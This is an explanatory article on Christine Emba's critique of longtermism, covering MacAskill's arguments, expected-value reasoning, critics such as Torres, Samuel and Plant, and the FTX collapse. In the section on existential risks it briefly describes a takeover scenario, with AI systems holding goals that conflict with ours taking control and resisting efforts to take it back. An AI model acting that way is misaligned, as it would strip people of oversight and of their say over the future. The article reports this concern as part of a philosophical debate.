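# Christine Emba's critique of longtermism

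## Who is Christine Emba, and what was she answering?

In 2022 Christine Emba, then an opinion columnist at The Washington Post, published "Why 'longtermism' isn't ethically sound". Longtermism holds that making the distant future go better is one of the key moral priorities for people alive today. Her short column attacked the version that the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill and many effective altruists promote. It still gets attention mostly because it appeared in a large general newspaper in the same year that, according to the philosopher Katie Steele (2022), longtermism jumped from philosophical discussion into the headlines.

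### Career and earlier work

Emba studied public and international affairs at Princeton and worked as a strategy analyst at the software company SAP. She then became a deputy editor at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research and forecasting business, where she focused on technology and innovation, according to Big Think's *Christine Emba*. After that, she held a fellowship in criticism at The New Criterion, a conservative review of arts and culture. She joined the Post in 2015 to cover "ideas and society" and also sat on its Editorial Board. Prospect magazine named her one of the world's top 50 thinkers in 2022, the year of the column.

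She left the Post in 2024 and has since been a staff writer at The Atlantic. By May 2025, when Jonah Goldberg interviewed her for *Incelphobia* (2025), an episode of a Dispatch podcast, she was a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington. Cardus's profile *Christine Emba* lists her subjects there as gender and sexuality, feminism, masculinity, youth culture and social norms. She is also a contributing writer at The New York Times, which ran her essay on consent in October 2026. Georgetown University's *Christine Emba*, a page for a fellowship she held there in spring 2026, lists both the AEI and Times positions. None of her listed subjects is the far future. She wrote the longtermism column as a generalist, and her sustained work in ethics is about how people treat each other in their personal lives.

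That work is *Rethinking Sex: A Provocation*, which came out in March 2022. It challenges a rule that many of her readers take for granted, that sex between adults is fine as long as everyone consents. Emba agrees that consent is necessary but denies that it is enough, because people who agreed to everything can still come away unhappy. In her account, dating apps have turned partners into commodities, and pornography has normalized some practices that dehumanize women. If consent were the only rule, it would be hard to say what had gone wrong in such cases, since nobody broke it.

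She adds a duty to "will the good of the other", a phrase she borrows from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who took the idea from Aristotle. In practice, this means considering how an act might affect the other person, and "choosing not to act if the outcome would be negative". By this standard, some consensual sex is still unethical. The standard is more demanding than consent and much harder to apply. Two people can establish whether both said yes, but they would also have to predict whether the encounter will be good for the other person, which depends partly on their view of what a good life contains. Some reviewers, including Ben Clarke in the Chicago Review of Books, gave Emba more credit for the issues she raised than for her solutions.

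Any link between the book and Emba's view of longtermism is a matter of interpretation. She can plausibly be read as distrusting any single, simple test for right action and starting instead from what someone owes to a particular person. Someone who thinks this way might well be uneasy about a theory that counts trillions of unborn strangers. But the principle from Aquinas does not rule longtermism out. People can will the good of those who will be alive in 2300, and few longtermists would object to thinking about how their actions affect others. The book indicates her sympathies but does not by itself provide an argument against longtermism.

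### Effective altruism and its turn to the future

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. MacAskill is one of its principal figures. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay in the journal Logos, quotes his definition, which adds that effective altruists also take "action on that basis".

The philosophical root is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", prompted by the plight of refugees from East Bengal. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that you should wade in, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer explained this with a principle: if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. The principle doesn't mention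 how far away the child is or how many other people could help, and Singer saw no reason why either should matter. So someone who buys new clothes when donating the money could save a distant child is doing something much like walking past the pond.

This is a reason to give, but it doesn't help you choose a charity. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in the United States in 2007, estimates what charities achieve per dollar. Two years later, in Oxford, MacAskill and a fellow philosopher, Toby Ord, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Comparing charities matters because the amount they achieve per dollar can differ hugely. If one charity prevents a death for every $5,000 it spends and another needs $100,000, a donor who moves $100,000 from the second to the first saves twenty people instead of one.

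Donors' commitments grew quickly. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* puts those made through affiliated nonprofits in the tens of billions of dollars. Criticism grew too, though at first little of it concerned the far future. The magazine quotes the philosopher Alice Crary, who described EA as a philosophy for "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". The complaint was that people who use a method that rewards relieving present suffering will see work on the causes of that suffering as a waste of time.

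Part of the movement then applied the same method to the far future. In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Wolfendale describes longtermism as the same optimization with a wider scope. Singer's pond example helps explain the step, because if distance in space does not weaken a child's claim to help, then arguably distance in time should not either.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because the distant child already exists and a donor can find out whether the help arrived. What people do now will partly determine who is alive in five centuries, and whether anyone is, and today's donors won't be around to check whether they helped.

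Longtermism also draws on the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second also prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived afterwards. From the early 2000s, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom built a research program around that idea. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which became a center of longtermist work until it closed in 2024. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" only in 2017, as Steele notes. Many effective altruists never adopted longtermism and kept working on global health or the welfare of farmed animals,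 so an objection to longtermism is not necessarily an objection to EA.

### The three premises of *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill made the case for longtermism to general readers in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. The argument has three premises: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better.

The first premise can be illustrated with a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail and leaves the shards. If a child cuts herself on them, it hardly seems to matter whether she does so next week or in a hundred years. In a sentence quoted in a critical UnHerd essay on the book, MacAskill writes that future people, "impartially considered", should count for no less than the present generation. The essay treats this as following from austere consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes matter morally, which leaves no real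 excuse for putting your own family ahead of strangers. But the premise doesn't require consequentialism. Someone who believes in rights can accept that a person born in 2150 has the same moral standing as one born in 1990, and "impartially considered" leaves room for special duties to children, friends or compatriots.

The premise that future people count, if they exist, leaves open the harder question of whether it is good to bring more of them into existence. The child on the trail will be hurt, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist to lose anything. Philosophers disagree about whether their absence is a loss, and much of the case for preventing extinction depends on the answer.

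The second premise, that there could be many future people, rests mostly on arithmetic. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000. If humanity lasts the remaining 700,000 years, the population stays near eight billion, and people live about seventy years, the whole population will be replaced some 10,000 times. That gives 80 trillion future people, or 10,000 for each person now alive. Nobody knows whether these assumptions will hold, but the premise requires only that the number *could* be large, and the conclusion holds even if the estimate is a thousand times too high.

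The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the most open to doubt. Many present actions will affect the distant future somehow, but an effect counts as help only if it is foreseeably good and lasts. MacAskill judges a possible change by how much better it makes the world while it lasts (its significance), how long it lasts (its persistence), and how differently things would have gone without the action that caused it (its contingency). A reform that someone else would have brought about ten years later scores badly on contingency, however good it is.

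MacAskill thinks values are one of the things we could lastingly influence today. He compares this to shaping molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but keeps the one it has once it cools. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, calls this the book's central metaphor. A society that fixed its values for good, a "lock-in", would impose them on descendants who may well know better. Stein therefore reads the book, at its best, as "an exercise in not knowing" that advises us to keep options open. This is a sensible response to ignorance and requires less foresight than steering toward a particular future, but someone still has to judge which of today's choices would close options off and which would have effects that fade in a generation or two.

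### Expected value and the list of risks

The premises are that the future matters and that we can affect it. To compare work on the future with alternatives such as buying malaria nets, longtermists usually use expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. For example, one program might be certain to save 1,000 lives, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction would prevent 80 trillion future lives, the second program is worth 80 million lives in expectation. It has the higher expected value at any probability above about one in 80 billion.

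That result assumes that a life that never begins counts as much as a life cut short. It also depends on a probability too small for anyone to measure. Longtermists often reply that the realistic odds are much better. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a defense of longtermism, suggests that the right policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 percent.

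Calculations like these also lead some philosophers from longtermism to *strong* longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important choices today. MacAskill has defended this view in academic work with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In his book for general readers, he argues for the weaker view that the far future is one key priority among others.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of this definition, which covers cases such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends, is disputed. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, objected that Bostrom counted any future that falls short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, and so committed longtermism to settling space and re-engineering the human species. The reply to Torres is that Bostrom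 does find such a future desirable, but longtermists don't have to, and that Ord later defined existential risk in terms of humanity's long-term potential. This helps but doesn't fully settle the disagreement, since people can differ just as sharply about what humanity's potential consists of.

Ord gave the best-known argument for ranking artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics above asteroids and nuclear war as existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020). Humans have survived some 3,000 centuries of asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural plagues. If these had carried even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving this long would have been about 5 percent, so the natural risk is probably lower. This inference is a little shaky, because only a species that survived could make it. New technologies have no such track record to offer reassurance. Nuclear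 war and climate change could be terrible, but Ord found it hard to see how either would kill everyone or make recovery impossible.

An engineered pathogen could be both highly contagious and highly lethal, a combination that is rare in nature. It would spread without further effort from its makers, and the tools for making one keep getting cheaper. The worry about AI is that systems more capable than people, with goals that conflict with ours, could take control and resist any attempt to take it back. Humanity would then lose its say over the future even if many people survived.

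Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. He put nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, and all natural risks together at one in ten thousand. These are one careful person's judgments, and there is no set of past cases to test the two largest against.

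## What does the column object to, and does the objection hold?

This account of Emba's column relies on independent writers who described it or quoted it briefly. The quotations come from Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (September 2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, who ran an initiative on AI and equality at the Council, an American ethics institute. They cite Emba as one of the sharp critics of MacAskill's idea. They report that she found it "compelling at first blush" but thought that "as a value system, its practical implications are worrisome". By their account, she took it to mean in practice seeing "preventing existential threats to humanity as the most valuable philanthropic cause". They also paraphrase her as granting that the idea can seem hard to disagree with.

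From there on, Kaspersen and Wallach make their own case and attribute none of it to Emba. They ask how much people today should give up for speculative threats, and who gets to decide. They imagine governments putting a quarter of all human resources into asteroid defense, and warn that longtermism could serve vested interests.

The phrase in Emba's headline, "isn't ethically sound", is a stronger charge than "worrisome". A view can have worrying implications and still be correct. Singer's pond argument also has a worrying implication, that people should give away the money they spend on clothes they don't need. To justify the stronger charge, a critic has to show that an implication really follows from the view's premises and is bad enough to discredit them.

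The only implication in the quoted passages is that existential threats rank above every other charitable cause. The obvious worry is that people who need help now would go without it, which the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer calls the Far-Future Priority Objection. Emba may have put it differently or had other worries, but her quoted words best support this version.

### How people alive now could lose out

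MacAskill's premises are that future people count and that there may be vast numbers of them. If so, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can do more good than guaranteed help today, and donors may therefore neglect people alive now.

Suppose a donor can afford one of two gifts (the figures are invented). Gift A saves 1,000 people for certain. Gift B lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, gift B saves 80 lives in expectation, so gift A is clearly better. Counting 100 trillion future people as well reverses the ranking, because gift B then saves about 1 million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as gift A.

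A critic gains little by disputing the size of the future. Gift B overtakes gift A once 100 billion lives are at stake, and at today's population and lifespans humanity would reach that total in under 900 years. Torres made a similar comparison with far bigger numbers in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Bostrom had calculated that 10²³ people could exist if humanity colonized the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that contains our galaxy. Helping 0.00000000001 percent of them would mean helping 10 billion people, ten times the billion on the other side of Torres's comparison. A critic who finds that example absurd because it depends on space colonies still has to answer the comparison between gifts A and B, which requires only that humanity survive on Earth for another 900 years.

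Applying a flat discount to future people doesn't help much either. If each of the 100 trillion counts a thousandth as much as a person alive today, gift B is still worth 1,080 lives and narrowly wins.

A discount that grows with distance has a larger effect. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that common-sense morality lets us favor those more closely related to us, so each generation may count for somewhat less than the one before. If each counts for 10 percent less and the population stays at 8 billion, all generations together never add up to more than ten times the present one, however long humanity lasts. Gift B is then worth at most 800 lives, and gift A is again better. With a discount of 5 percent, the limit doubles to 1,600 and gift B is better. The ranking depends on whether the discount is above or below 8 percent, and it is hard to imagine an argument from kinship that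 could settle that. A steep discount also has ugly results. At 10 percent, someone fifty generations from now counts for about half a percent of a person, so burying waste that will poison people then would hardly matter.

The remaining step, from large numbers to a preference for gift B, requires treating a one-in-100-million chance like any other. If donors in 100 million worlds all chose gift B, they would save one world on average, and the donors in all the others would have passed up 1,000 certain rescues for nothing. Some philosophers accept this. Others think anyone who reasons this way can be exploited, since a stranger could always promise a reward large enough to make up for the tiny chance of getting it.

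Longtermists often say they don't need such long shots. They argue that existential risks are about as likely as other dangers people routinely guard against, such as car crashes. But one donor can remove only a tiny part of the total risk. If $50 billion of work lowered the risk by one percentage point, and every dollar contributed equally, a $5 million gift would lower it by one in a million. That is still a small number, but it is less troubling if the gift is part of a larger effort that is likely to work, much as one vote is part of an election.

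### A key priority or the most important one?

In his book, MacAskill defends only the claim that the far future is *a* key priority. A donor who accepts that claim can justifiably choose gift A, as long as someone is also working on gift B. Strong longtermism, which he and Greaves defend in their academic work, implies that gift B is the better choice. Emba's phrase "the most valuable philanthropic cause" fits strong longtermism better than it fits the book's claim, so one reply to her is that she attacked a position MacAskill carefully avoided in the book.

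That reply is fair to the book but doesn't fully answer the objection. Torres quotes Greaves and MacAskill as saying that, when evaluating actions, we can "often simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the view and argues that Torres misportrays it. The quoted sentence does include the words "in the first instance", and it concerns how to compare actions rather than how much people are worth. Still, someone who compares gifts A and B by this method will give almost no weight to the 1,000 people whom gift A would save.

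It is also unclear what stops the weaker claim from becoming a stronger one. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, grants that MacAskill's definition sounds modest, "even platitudinous", but calls the view radical because of how far ahead longtermists look. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* traces the moderate and radical versions to the same idea, that the right response to something valuable is to maximize it. Someone who accepts the calculation for gift B but wants to stop at "one priority among several" needs a reason to stop there. Respectable reasons include special duties to people alive now, a limit on what morality can demand, and distrust of very small probabilities, but each of these also weakens the case for gift B.

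Proponents have estimated that explicitly longtermist causes receive less than 0.001 percent of world output a year, and Ord suggested that humanity start by spending more on protecting its future than it does on ice cream. Humanity could do that without abandoning the poor. Some of the work also helps people today, since vaccines and antivirals developed for the worst imaginable pandemic are useful in ordinary ones. But Ord proposed this only as a starting point and left open how much to spend after that.

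The movement's record doesn't settle whether longtermism has led it to neglect the poor. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits it with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell, mostly those of young children in poor countries. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement's spending in its title. Olvera's total is impressive, but it can't show whether the share of spending that goes to the poor is rising or falling.

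### Plant's doubts and a longtermist's answer

Michael Plant, the philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, wanted to share MacAskill's enthusiasm but couldn't. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, points out that the book's three premises don't establish a priority. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority of our time. Plant complains that MacAskill neither defines "key priority" nor compares the far future with rivals such as global poverty, so readers can't tell how much they should shift away from present needs.

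A longtermist who answered Plant on the Forum accepted that the book may be too vague here, and went much further than MacAskill. Ideally, this longtermist wrote, society would reorient itself entirely toward the far future. Virtually the whole machine learning community would work on aligning AI, and every philosopher would study how to improve the long-term future. People in need would still get help, because a society that let them die in the street would be too unstable to concentrate on the future.

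This is one enthusiast's opinion, but it should interest anyone who shares Emba's unease. Such a society does look after people alive now, but it does so because they are useful to later generations. The argument gives no protection to anyone whose suffering wouldn't hinder those generations.

Plant also doubts that the premise "future people count" is as simple as MacAskill makes it sound. He points out that most people of the far future are only hypothetical, and asks how we can harm or benefit someone who doesn't exist. He says many philosophers accept something like the "intuition of neutrality", the view that making people happy is good but creating happy people is neither good nor bad. If they are right, the value of gift B falls from 1 million lives back to about 80.

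MacAskill rejects neutrality and adopts something close to the total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The total view implies the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one of people with excellent lives. MacAskill doesn't think this is a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant complains that MacAskill spends about four pages defending a view that philosophers dispute fiercely, after telling readers at the start that his premises aren't particularly controversial.

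The Forum author replied that neutrality is compatible with much of longtermism. If humanity survives, it still matters whether future people live under a permanent tyranny. MacAskill makes the same point in the book. This is a good defense of longtermism in general but a weaker one of the priority Emba objected to. Plant answered that longtermists' favorite cause is preventing existential risks so that many happy generations can exist, and that neutrality reduces or removes that benefit. The Forum author's best response was that AI could also lock in a terrible future without killing everyone, so work on AI would remain important even if work on purely lethal threats became less so.

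They also disagreed about whether we can help future people at all. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and so who is born. Plant argues that if a policy leads to Bob's birth instead of Angela's, it hasn't made life better for either of them. The Forum author asked readers to imagine burying millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. Doing so would change who is born, so by the same reasoning it would harm nobody in particular, yet it would obviously be wrong. This example convincingly shows that we can wrong future people without making any particular person worse off than they would have been, but it doesn't show that failing to create people is wrong, and gift B's million depends on that claim.

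Plant's argument is stronger when he asks for a precedent. MacAskill's longest example of lasting influence is the abolition of slavery. Plant says that even if the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, that would be a magnificent achievement but a short one on a scale of a million years. The Forum author answered that people now have the means to destroy humanity, which they lacked in the past. This seems right for extinction, which lasts without anyone having to maintain it, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend on finding past reforms that held for millennia. But a donor still needs some reason to think that a particular gift makes extinction less likely.

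### Does concern about AI need longtermism?

Plant's last objection was that longtermism may not change much, because we already have reason to care about AI, pandemics and war. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, he thought artificial general intelligence had become "a very present concern".

The two gifts show how this could be true. If gift B cut the risk of extinction by one in a million instead of one in 100 million, it would save 8,000 of the people now alive in expectation. It would beat gift A eight times over without counting a single future person. The break-even point is a cut of one in 8 million. Put in money, if good charities can save a life for $5,000, then lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $400 billion for the sake of people alive today. (This assumes that charities could go on saving lives at that price however much they received, which they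 couldn't.)

Some people who build AI think the risk is large and near. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed. His personal estimate is that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), though he considers current risks low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

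In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, issue 81 of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew more than 110 million views, and people wanted to know why companies were racing toward something that "could destroy us". That worry is about people alive now, and people can share it without having read Parfit.

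A 10 percent chance of extinction would mean 800 million expected deaths among people now living. To match gift A, a donor would have to remove only one part in 800,000 of that risk. If Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, the donor would have to remove one part in 8,000.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that journalists hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title and take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Other researchers also see a risk. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but these answers are guesses too. Gold's criticism is a good reason not to treat 10 percent as a measurement, but it doesn't justify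 treating the risk as zero. The case on present-day grounds would hold even if the probability were much lower.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much a given sum lowers the risk, whereas the donor can count the people saved by gift A. This is true even if the estimated risk is high. Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. A donor could take this as a sign that more research is badly needed, or that nobody knows what to fund. Some gifts could make things worse, for instance if work meant to improve safety helped a company build more powerful systems sooner.

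Longtermism still affects how long a donor should keep choosing gift B. Someone who cares only about people alive today should switch back to gift A once gift B cuts the risk by less than one in 8 million. Someone who also counts 100 trillion future people should stay with gift B until the cut falls to one in 100 billion, long after the cheap and promising work has run out. Emba's objection applies fully between those two points, because the people whom gift A would have saved lose out for the sake of people who don't yet exist.

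## Where did the column stand in the press debate, before and after FTX?

Emba's column was a small part of the extensive coverage of MacAskill's book. An effective altruist keeping a running list had counted 21 podcast appearances, 32 articles and 8 other items by 23 September 2022. MacAskill wrote at least six of the articles, for The New York Times, the BBC, Foreign Affairs and others. The New Yorker ran a 10,000-word profile of him, and Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". The blogger Scott Alexander joked that if the point of publishing a book is a public relations campaign, MacAskill was "the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary called the book's launch a "coming out party" for a tradition that had been influential in Silicon Valley and elite universities but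 little noticed elsewhere.

The Washington Post published both sides of the debate. Besides Emba's column, it ran "Want Politics to Be Better? Focus on Future Generations", which MacAskill wrote with Tyler John.

### How far should concern for the future go?

The critic closest to Emba was Sigal Samuel (2022), who wrote *Effective altruism's most controversial idea* for Vox. Samuel compared longtermism to a train with three stations. The first is the view that the long-term future matters more than we usually admit, the second is that it matters more than anything else, and the third, which she called "galaxy-brain longtermism", is that people should take big risks to make it utopian. She advised getting off at the first station.

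Samuel noticed that MacAskill and Greaves answer some objections to strong longtermism by narrowing it. They set aside minuscule probabilities and recommend only actions that look good across most imaginable futures. She argued that strong longtermism, narrowed this way, recommends little that the weak version doesn't. Her conclusion doesn't quite follow, because two people can agree on which projects are worth funding and still disagree about when to stop funding them.

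Samuel also raised the objection that Emba's words suggest, that people in misery need help now. MacAskill told her that moving some money from present people to longtermist causes wouldn't violate anyone's rights. Samuel replied that withholding money for health care or housing does harm people, even if only by omission. Greaves, one of longtermism's leading defenders, told her that she feels awful whenever she walks past a homeless person, but still thinks she is right to support longtermist causes instead. MacAskill was less definite, writing on the last page of his book that he doesn't know how much people today should sacrifice for the future, which Samuel considered the key question.

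Samuel's most practical suggestion came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. A donor first divides the budget according to how plausible each moral outlook seems, rather than how many people might benefit. The donor then adjusts for unusually good opportunities and for how much is at stake under each outlook. Someone who finds longtermism 40 percent plausible would start by giving it 40 percent of the money, whether the number of future lives at stake is a trillion or a trillion trillion. This would keep the sheer number of possible future people from outweighing people alive now. But the method has no firm basis for setting the percentages, and Samuel asked who gets to choose them.

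Peter Singer similarly worried that seeing current problems in terms of extinction risk "can shrink those problems to almost nothing". Singer also argued, Crary reports, that fighting poverty is a good bet whether or not this is a pivotal moment in history. If it is, people who escape poverty and get an education are as likely as almost anything else to push events in the right direction, and if it isn't, they will still be better off. The second claim is secure, but the first is doubtful, since a longtermist can reply that a dollar spent on malaria nets does much less about engineered pathogens than one spent on biosecurity.

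Kelsey Piper, also at Vox, defended effective altruism in "Caring About The Future Doesn't Mean Ignoring The Present", using GiveWell's data to argue that it was "growing on all fronts". Rebecca Ackermann's "Inside effective altruism", published in MIT Technology Review in October 2022, was much more hostile, but its figures support Piper's argument and show that the movement hadn't abandoned the poor. In 2021 alone, GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication, which by its own estimate saved more than 36,000 lives. Open Philanthropy had given $260 million over its whole existence to work on risks from advanced AI.

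### Torres and the charge of salesmanship

Émile Torres distrusted even the mild version of longtermism. Torres (2022) argued in *Selling "longtermism"*, an essay for Salon, that MacAskill had settled on it for marketing reasons. The best evidence is a 2019 Forum post in which MacAskill compared two definitions. The first described a particular concern with making the long run go well, and the second was the view that we should be *most* concerned about long-run outcomes. MacAskill thought the second view was "probably right", but he came to favor the first definition because it appealed to much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, and because longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public accepted it.

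This helps Emba's case, because if MacAskill believed the stronger view and put the milder one forward partly for strategic reasons, she wasn't inventing an opponent when she responded to the stronger one. Torres went further and called the campaign a "grift", which seems unfair because campaigners routinely ask for the part of their program that others can accept, and MacAskill told Samuel openly that he was sympathetic to strong longtermism.

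Some of Torres's other evidence is weaker. MacAskill said he had left the prospect of vast numbers of digital minds out of the book for lack of space, but Torres guessed that he really feared it would sound too strange. Torres also suspected that Ord had chosen one in six as the total existential risk this century because those are the memorable odds of Russian roulette. Both guesses could be right, but Torres had no direct evidence for them.

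A year before the book came out, Torres had written in Current Affairs that longtermism resembled a secular religion, with AI as both its greatest danger and its savior. If superintelligent AI had the right goals, it could help humanity deal with every other risk, from asteroids to climate change. Torres quoted an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that every $100 spent on making superintelligence safe would be worth as much as saving a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ people could exist in the future.

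The assumption about AI behind this estimate is fairly modest, though the result sounds absurd. For $100 to be worth a trillion lives out of 10²⁴, it has to lower the risk by one in a trillion, so $1 billion has to lower it by one in 100,000. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that is one life saved for every $12,500. GiveWell's figures for malaria come to about $5,200 a life, so malaria work would save more than twice as many of these lives per dollar. The increase to a trillion lives per $100 comes entirely from counting future people. Objections to the result should therefore address how Greaves and MacAskill count those people before addressing what they assume about AI.

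Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, answered on the Forum that Torres had quoted selectively. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be reducing existential risk. Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Balwit pointed out that Bostrom isn't one. Torres also quoted Bostrom calling the collapse of civilization "a small misstep for mankind" but left out the next line, where he says we should perhaps view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

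Torres replied that Balwit was wrong about almost everything and had a conflict of interest because she was defending her boss. The conflict was real, but it doesn't affect whether the missing words are in Bostrom's papers, and Balwit had the stronger argument about these quotations. She conceded, however, that many longtermist researchers encourage people to work on existential risks instead of smaller problems, so the priority that troubled Emba doesn't depend on Torres's quotations.

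### Whose interests does longtermism serve?

Other critics focused more on who funded longtermism. In their Carnegie Council essay, Kaspersen and Wallach asked readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. Regulating the present harms would cut into profits, so the billionaire funds thinkers who talk about the distant danger, so that the public believes someone is handling the big problem and worries less about the small ones. They thought this was already happening with AI, and said it was "no coincidence" that institutes studying its existential risks got much of their money from billionaires who were building it.

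The overlap in funding matters, but it doesn't show why the donors gave. Some may have funded this research because they feared what they were building. The strategy could also backfire, because telling governments that a product might kill everyone gives them a strong reason to regulate it. MacAskill suggested that the world might want to regulate or slow down certain areas of AI. Kaspersen and Wallach replied that someone still has to decide which areas are dangerous, and feared that talk of the long term would distract from AI products already in use.

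Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, made a socialist case in the magazine's *Defective Altruism* against "earning to give", the advice to take a highly paid job and donate much of the salary. If bankers' money would do more good elsewhere, he argued, taxing them would be much more effective than hoping they stay generous for thirty years. The philosopher Brian Berkey has answered such objections by pointing out that they concern what works best, and so rest on effective altruism's own premises. Robinson accepted that a socialist could technically be an effective altruist, but thought the actual movement spent its time debating how rich people should spend their money.

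He was just as dismissive of longtermism. He thought the sensible part was old, since people had discussed justice between generations for decades, and the new part was "barmy plans" to settle space and fill it with simulated people. This leaves out the claim that matters most in practice and fits neither description, that governments and donors spend far too little on preventing extinction.

Ackermann reported that a political action committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in a 2022 Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon, which Flynn lost. He campaigned on economic growth and preparing for pandemics and other disasters. Many voters found this far-fetched, even during a pandemic, and one called him "Mr. Creepy Funds".

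Ackermann described the dangers longtermists worry about as "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told her it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good means working on artificial general intelligence while people are starving. Gebru's complaint is close to Emba's, but Gebru also suspected that researchers had started from the conclusion they wanted and justified it afterwards.

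### How effective altruists received the column

These longer attacks drew answers, but no direct reply to Emba from MacAskill or any other effective altruist is known. The compiler of the list of coverage, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, starred favorites, including the critical articles by Samuel and Torres. Emba's column got no star and only the comment "Short Article". The compiler also called the piece by MacAskill and John in the same paper a "short article", so the comment wasn't necessarily a slight. Still, the column's treatment in the list suggests that effective altruists saw little in it that they felt they had to answer.

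When someone pointed out that the list was missing another essay by Torres, someone else replied that anyone can make longtermism look bad by adding up its supporters' wildest statements, and praised MacAskill for keeping to a commonsense version. That may be a good answer to Torres, but Emba's quoted objection was to the priority given to existential threats, which is not one of those wild statements.

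### What FTX changed

MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried since 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and MacAskill advised him to earn to give. In February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including through the safe development of AI. The announcement listed MacAskill as one of the fund's four team members, although he later described himself as an unpaid adviser. According to Crary, the fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he advised.

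*What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous writer who warned in September 2022 that any scandal involving Bankman-Fried would inevitably damage the movement. Two months later, FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, declared bankruptcy. In November 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy.

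Julia Wise, the community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the New Statesman (2023) that she had felt "horrified and disappointed". MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried and FTX had enjoyed a lot of goodwill, some of it because of ideas he had spent his career promoting. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he added. He insisted that effective altruists should reject the idea that the ends justify the means, and pointed to passages in his book where he had rejected it. He also admitted that he had probably been wrong to regard warnings about the misuse of effective altruist ideas as speculative.

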